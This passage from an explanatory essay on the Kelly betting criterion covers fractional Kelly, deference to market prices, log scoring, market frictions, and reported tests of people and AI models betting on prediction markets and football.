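Abram Demski, who had argued that the case for Kelly rests on logarithmic utility, objected to this reasoning in the comments on SimonM's post. Suppose one coin is known to land heads 60% of the time, and another is equally likely to be a 50% coin or a 70% coin. For a single flip, both coins have a 60% probability of heads, so any given stake yields the same expected log wealth on either. The 60% already includes the bettor's doubts about the coin, so a bettor with logarithmic utility should stake full Kelly on their final probability. If their forecasts have been running too high, they should correct the forecasts. Browne and Whitt (1996) proved a formal version in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, where the best stake depends only on the average of the bettor's updated beliefs about the coin.

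The two sides average over different things. Baker and McHale average over estimates that vary around a fixed true probability, which favours a smaller stake. Demski fixes the estimate and lets the true probability vary around it, which favours full Kelly. *Why fractional Kelly?* simulates Demski's case, using true probabilities that vary around a correct estimate of 70% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best stake fell only from 40% to 38%, and in theory it should not have changed.

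Whether estimation error is a reason to bet less than full Kelly depends on whether the bettor has already corrected the estimate. Suppose someone bets at even odds on many coins, some biased towards heads and some towards tails, whose true Kelly fractions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The bettor's raw estimates of these fractions have errors of the same size. When a raw estimate is 20%, the true fraction is on average only 10%, because high estimates tend to include upward errors. The bettor can stake half Kelly on the raw estimate of 60% heads, or correct the estimate to 55% and stake full Kelly, and the stake is 10% either way. A bettor who both corrects the estimate and halves the stake allows for the same error twice, and gives up a quarter of their growth.

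SimonM replied that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be someone who should not bet. Someone who gives every team a 50% chance may be right half the time, but will lose money to a bookmaker who knows the teams. Demski answered that this is a reason to learn from the bookmaker's odds. He did not oppose fractional Kelly, and agreed that full Kelly seems too high "in some sense".

### Half Kelly as deference to the market

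Fractional Kelly is in fact a way to learn from the odds. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that staking a share λ of the Kelly fraction is the same as staking full Kelly on a mixture of one's own probability and the market's price:

λ(p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m

If a contract costs 0.50 and a bettor believes it is worth 0.60, half Kelly is a stake of 10% of their bankroll. Someone who believes it is worth 0.55 and bets full Kelly would stake the same fraction. A half-Kelly bettor therefore acts as if the contract's true value lies halfway between their own estimate and the market price.

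In the simplest case, the bettor's probability is based on t observations and the market's on t′ others, and the right λ is t/(t + t′). Half Kelly then suits someone who has as much information as the market, but different information, and one-third Kelly suits someone who has half as much. Most people should probably choose a low λ, since the plain average of all the forecasts in an online contest called ProbabilitySports beat 99.7% of the participants.

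SimonM's post quotes an example from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, written after the 2020 US presidential election. If the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave a candidate 90% and the betting markets gave 62%, Mowshowitz would put the chance at about 80%. A full Kelly bettor would stake 74% of wealth using the site's forecast and 47% using his blended figure.

Averaging isn't always the right way to combine two opinions. If one detective thinks a suspect is 40% likely to be guilty because of a bloody sock, and another thinks 20% because of an overheard conversation, the evidence together may justify more than 40%. But bettors can't see what evidence went into a market price, so they often can't tell whether their own evidence is new.

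A bettor who doesn't know which λ to use can raise it after successes and lower it after failures, as Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest. One way to do this is to set aside half the bankroll and bet full Kelly with the rest, without moving money between the two. The share at risk grows if the bettor's forecasts beat the market's and shrinks if they don't, and the bettor can never lose more than half the original bankroll.

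Other ways of being cautious can change which bets a person makes. *Kelly Bet or Update?* describes someone who cuts all their probabilities of winning by a tenth. At even money, this person won't bet on a 55% chance, because they treat it as 49.5%. A fractional Kelly bettor still makes the bet, but with a smaller stake.

Deference to the market and risk aversion are separate reasons to stake less, so a bettor may need to allow for both. When the edge is small, someone with relative risk aversion R = 2 stakes about half of what the Kelly formula gives for their final probability. If that probability is halfway between their first estimate and the market price, they stake about a quarter of what the formula gives for the first estimate. Many traders use quarter Kelly.

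### What people do with a 60% coin

People who have never heard of Kelly also tend to stake less than the formula gives, but this does not protect them if their stakes are erratic. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2016) describes how players bet in Haghani and Dewey's $25 coin-flipping experiment. Most were economics and finance students or young professionals from finance firms. They had read in bold type that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. They could bet any part of their balance on heads or tails, and learned about the $250 limit only when they came near it.

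A player who always staked the same share of their money on heads, anywhere from 10% to 20%, would have had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit, but only 21% of the players reached it. The game was worth just under $240 to someone betting that way, but the average payout was $91, and a third of the players finished with less than they started with.

The average bet was 15% of the player's money, which is below the Kelly fraction and sensible in a game with a limit. But players bet too little on some flips and far too much on others. Eighteen of them staked everything on a single flip. Some raised their bets after losing to try to win the money back. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once and 48% did so more than five times, although betting on tails always had a negative expected return. The players who bet on tails most often were more likely to do it just after a run of heads, as if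 tails were due. Two of the five players who had heard of the Kelly criterion still did badly. One barely doubled their money, and the other was only back to even after about 100 flips.

The experiment had few participants, and players may have been careless with $25 that they had not earned. No one seems to have repeated it exactly. The closest related work, *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing* (Atanasov, Dana and colleagues, 2019), found that people don't raise their bets enough when they have a larger edge or more money to bet with. Intensive training reduced both errors but did not remove them.

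### Counting future earnings

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that young people with a known edge should stake more of their savings than the usual calculation suggests. In its example, an even-money bet has a 75% chance of winning, so the Kelly fraction is one half. Most people find that stake frighteningly large, but a young doctor who loses all her savings can still expect decades of income. If counting her future earnings adds 20% to her wealth, the stake rises to 60% of her savings. If those earnings are worth more than her savings, she should bet all her savings.

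This is still the Kelly criterion, applied to a bankroll that includes future earnings. On the 60% coin, a person whose future earnings are worth four times their savings should stake all of their savings on one flip. The post also compares keeping $10,000 with flipping a fair coin that leaves a person with either $100 or $1 million. Someone with logarithmic utility who counts only savings is indifferent between the two, but a person with a good career ahead of them should prefer the coin.

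Commenters objected that future earnings are hard to spend today, and that people would bet less freely if they felt their whole career was at risk. The post's author, who is 33 and has two children, agreed that he would not go all in if all his future income were at stake. When another commenter asked about SimonM's warning that bettors rarely know their edge, the author largely accepted it and wrote that most people who bet in busy financial or prediction markets have a negative edge. Without a positive edge, the right stake is zero, even when future earnings are counted. He recommends that young people avoid those markets and take their risks elsewhere, for example by hiring a tutor or asking for more money before accepting a job.

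## What does Kelly betting have to do with forecasting and prediction markets?

A Kelly bettor's wealth grows over time if their probabilities are more accurate than the market's prices, and shrinks if they are less accurate. Suppose a bettor who assigns probability p to an event stakes the Kelly fraction, (p − m)/(1 − m), on a contract priced at m. The bet multiplies their wealth by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The same multipliers apply when p is below m and the bettor bets against the event. For the 60% coin at a price of 0.50, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8.

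### Wealth as a forecasting score

The logarithmic scoring rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 60% scores ln 0.6, or −0.51, and one who gave it 50% scores −0.69. Scores closer to zero are better. The logarithm of p/m is ln p − ln m, so for every Kelly bet

change in log wealth = bettor's score − market's score

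In the example the difference is 0.18, which is the logarithm of 1.2. These differences add up from bet to bet, so a Kelly bettor who beats the market's score by an average of 0.01 multiplies their money by about 2.7 over 100 contracts. A Kelly bettor who gives an event a 100% probability stakes everything on it, and if it doesn't happen, they go bankrupt and their score is minus infinity.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a forecast is from the true probabilities. It is the average amount of log score that a forecaster loses by using the forecast instead of the truth, and it is zero only when the two are the same. If the true probability is t and the forecast is q, the divergence is

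D(t, q) = t ln(t/q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test of AI models on football betting, use it to write a bettor's expected growth rate as

g = D(t, m) − D(t, p)

In words, growth is the market's distance from the truth minus the bettor's.

A bettor can therefore lose money even when they are right about whether the price is too high or too low. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, the market price is 0.50 and a bettor believes the chance is 80%. The bettor is right to buy, but full Kelly has them stake 60% of their wealth. The market's divergence from the truth is 0.020 and the bettor's is 0.105, so log wealth falls by an average of 0.085 per bet, and a typical bettor loses about 8% of their wealth each time. Their wealth would grow with any belief between 50% and about 69%. Half Kelly is equivalent to acting on a belief of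 65%, so they would stake 30% and their wealth would grow by about 1.5% per bet.

When an outcome is nearly certain, a Kelly bettor's forecast can be closer to the truth in percentage points than the market's, and the bettor can still lose money over time. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening, the price is 0.90 and the bettor believes the chance is 99%. The bettor is off by four points and the market by five. But the bettor expects to lose one bet in 100 and actually loses one in 20, so their log wealth falls by about 0.025 per bet on average.

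### A market of Kelly bettors

If everyone in a market bets Kelly, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this by finding the price at which the number of shares traders want to buy equals the number others want to sell. For example, two traders have $100 each, and one thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening while the other thinks it has a 40% chance. At a price of 0.60, the first stakes $50 on yes and the second stakes $33.33 on no. Each gets 83.3 shares, so the bets match.

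If the event happens, the first trader has $133.33 and the second has $66.67. Suppose they then bet on another event of the same kind and their probabilities are unchanged. The price is now two-thirds of 80% plus one-third of 40%, or 67%. If the first event had not happened, the price would have been 50%.

Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the two traders are equally likely to be right. After a yes, the observer should give the first trader a two-thirds chance of being right, which is that trader's share of the money. The market price therefore adjusts to results even though neither trader's beliefs change. In a simulation with 100 traders whose beliefs never changed, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far.

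They also prove that, over any series of events, such a market's total log score falls short of the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the money that trader started with. With 100 equally rich traders, the shortfall is at most about 4.6, however many events there are. The short proof is that a trader who beats the market gains a larger share of the money, and that share can't exceed 100%.

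The theorems assume that traders pay no fees, ignore their own effect on the price and, if they bet full Kelly, learn nothing from the price. When traders bet fractional Kelly, each one's weight in the price is their wealth times the fraction they use. If the 80% trader in the example had bet half Kelly, the first price would have been 53%. Fractional betting also moves money between traders more slowly. In another simulation, with everyone betting one-fifth Kelly, the price kept swinging with recent results after the overall frequency had settled.

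### Kelly contests between forecasters

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses the same idea to compare forecasts that change over time, such as a team's chance of winning during a match. Bob and Alice each forecast a basketball game at the start of every quarter. Bob gives the home team an 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% chance of winning, while Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Their average log scores are equal, whoever wins.

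Beuoy gives Alice and Bob $50 each and lets them bet Kelly against each other, adjusting their positions every quarter. The first price is 65%. When Bob lowers his forecast to 50% in the second quarter, his holdings are worth $45. By the end he has lost $9.45 regardless of who wins the game, because all their bets cancel out once they agree on 80%. Bob loses because he repeatedly moves to Alice's forecast one quarter after she does.

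In Beuoy's simulations, this contest was generally better at distinguishing a correct model from an incorrect one than average scores were. But it measures each forecaster against the others, so it doesn't penalize a mistake they all share. If the home team's chance of winning in the last quarter were really 50%, Alice would still win the contest because she reached 80% first.

### When do accurate forecasters profit?

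Someone who bets without compounding can make money with forecasts that would ruin a Kelly bettor. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, study rules for turning forecasts into bets. One of them buys shares in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. If the trader buys 2(p − m) shares, the expected profit before costs is

(m − t)² − (p − t)² + (p − m)²

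The first two terms compare the market's squared error with the forecaster's, and the third is a bonus for disagreeing with the market. For the bettor who believed 80% when the truth was 60% and the price was 0.50, the first two terms add up to −0.03 and the bonus is 0.09, so the bettor makes 6 cents per contract on average. A Kelly bettor with the same beliefs would lose almost everything in the long run.

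Gu and colleagues also give an example with three possible outcomes in which a forecaster is more accurate than the market by squared error but loses money by betting Kelly. The forecaster's log score, however, is much worse than the market's. A Kelly bettor whose expected log score beats the market's always has a positive expected profit before costs, because expected wealth rises whenever expected log wealth does. A Kelly bettor should therefore judge forecasts by the log score.

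The results of the tests on real questions are harder to explain. The tests simulated trading on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, using archived prices from the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. Betting in proportion to the gap between forecast and price returned 39% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while full Kelly lost nearly everything with both. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, full Kelly multiplied the money about thirteenfold, but the margin of error ran from near-total loss to a gain of more than a millionfold.

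Gu and colleagues attribute full Kelly's losses to its sensitivity to inaccurate probabilities. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 beat the market on the log score, so full Kelly should have made money using their forecasts if each bet had settled before the next began. The data include several forecasts of the same event made at different times, and the overlapping bets may explain the losses.

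### Bet or update

Some LessWrong users settle disagreements by a rule called "bet or update", under which two people should either move their probabilities until they agree or bet money on the disputed claim. A stricter version, "Kelly bet or update", also fixes the size of the bet. If someone is 80% sure of a claim and a friend offers even odds against it, the Kelly stake is 60% of their bankroll. Someone who will risk only $5 should admit that they are less sure than they said, or explain why their utility is so far from logarithmic.

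Even people who like the Kelly rule find it alarming to apply to their savings. One suggestion is that they set aside a fund of perhaps $100 and use the rule to bet with it. They can take money out but never add any, so if they lose most of the fund, they have to win it back by betting well.

Refusing a bet does not always mean that a person should lower their probability. Suppose there is gold behind one of a million doors. A host picks the right door and two others at random, then points to one of the three at random and offers an even bet that the gold is there. The player should refuse because the chance is only one in three, even though the host has raised it from one in a million. The offer of a bet can also be a warning, since the person offering has often thought harder about the question.

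People can also move their estimate partway toward the market price and bet on the remaining difference, as with Zvi Mowshowitz's blended forecast for the 2020 election.

### What the formula leaves out

Polymarket and Kalshi match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the prices and quantities that traders are offering. The spread is the gap between the lowest selling price and the highest buying price. Suppose the middle of the spread is 0.50, the lowest selling price is 0.52 and the fee is one cent. A buyer who thinks the event has a 60% chance pays 0.53 instead of 0.50, so the Kelly stake falls from 20% to 15% of their bankroll and the growth rate halves. A trader whose probability lies inside the spread should not bet.

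Gu and colleagues incurred these costs when they let Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days with $200. It finished with $361 after paying $26 in fees, about a cent per share. It sized its bets in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the market price, rather than by the Kelly criterion. Without its three best and three worst trades, its return falls from 80% to 24%.

A Kelly bettor in a small market has to allow for the price rising as they buy. In August 2026, 87% of the markets on US congressional races held less than $10,000, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), and a modest bet could move their odds. Manifolio, a tool released in August 2023, adjusts Kelly bets for this effect on Manifold, a site where people bet play money against an automated market maker.

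The correction can be large. Suppose a market maker holds 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares and sets prices to keep the product of the two holdings constant. The price of a yes share starts at 0.50. A person with 1,000 units of play money who believes yes has a 60% chance would stake 200 if the price stayed fixed. Because their bet raises the price, their best stake is about 106, which moves the price to 0.55.

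Money in a long-dated contract can't earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract costs 0.90, settles in two years and has a 95% chance of paying. The Kelly formula gives a stake of half the bankroll, but the expected return is 5.6% over the two years, while a safe account paying 3.25% a year would return 6.6%. The right stake is zero unless the exchange also pays interest. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (Feil and Nendel, 2026) notes that Polymarket was paying 3.25% a year on some long-dated positions in July 2026.

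A contract can also settle the wrong way, for instance after a dispute about ambiguous wording. If the chance of this is 3%, a contract on an event with a 95% chance pays out 92.3% of the time. At a price of 0.90, the Kelly stake falls from 50% to 23% of the bankroll. In their live test, Gu and colleagues avoided contracts with ambiguous rules.

Finally, traders usually hold several contracts at once. If someone bets at even odds on two independent 60% coins simultaneously, the best stake is 19.2% of wealth on each, slightly less than the 20% for one coin alone. If the coins always land the same way, the best stake is 10% on each. A trader who stakes 20% on both then has 40% of their wealth on effectively one bet, which is enough to shrink that wealth over time if they keep betting this way. Contracts on different races in the same election often move together.

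The best stakes quickly become hard to compute as the number of bets grows, because N yes-or-no bets have 2^N possible combinations of results. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* puts the practical limit of checking every combination at about 24 bets. The paper offers a faster method that handles hundreds of bets, but only if they are independent. For larger problems, it also suggests ranking the bets by the growth each would bring alone and finding the best stakes for only the top few. This gives a usable set of stakes and a lower bound on the achievable growth.

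### Who uses it, and who makes money

Bill Benter, for example, adapted Kelly to these problems when he bet on horse races in Hong Kong. According to Grady and colleagues, he combined his computer model's probabilities with the public's odds, bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake, and limited his bets because they moved the odds against him.

More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the US midterm elections of November 2026 lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million. These figures do not show how people sized their bets. An account may have lost because its owner had the wrong probabilities, staked too much, or made a sensible bet that failed.

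Some AI agents also use Kelly to size their bets. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, which trades on Polymarket. It ranks contracts by expected return per month, so a small profit next week can rank above a larger one next year. It then bets quarter Kelly on at most four contracts at a time. Fixed rules outside the language model limit how much the agent can put into contracts on the same event and stop new bets after a large drawdown.

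When Wang and colleagues replayed this system's archived decisions, it returned 15.9% on the money staked, while betting $10 on every contract that looked favourable lost 10.7%. The profit may well have been luck, because the replay covered only 42 trades and the forecasts behind them had an average squared error of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. In live trading, the agent had made $53.92 from 20 predictions.

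Grady and colleagues ran a larger test in KellyBench, published in April 2026. They gave five AI models past football data and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%, and the models had to place at least one bet of at least a penny on every match day. Every model lost money on average, from 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 90% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

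The models' forecasts were the main problem, since all five had worse log scores than the bookmakers on the bets they placed. GPT-5.4's score was worse by 0.016 per bet, and it made an average of 115 bets. At full Kelly, with one bet at a time and no margin, it would have lost about 84% of its bankroll, so its small stakes prevented much larger losses.

Many runs also failed to stake as planned. In seven, the model wrote code for Kelly betting but never used it. One Kimi K2.5 run had a correct quarter-Kelly function but accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. A GPT-5.4 run handled its lack of an edge better. It concluded that it could not reliably beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

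These results apply to the models of early 2026. But later that year, Gu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were more accurate than market prices, although on different questions and without a bookmaker's margin to overcome.
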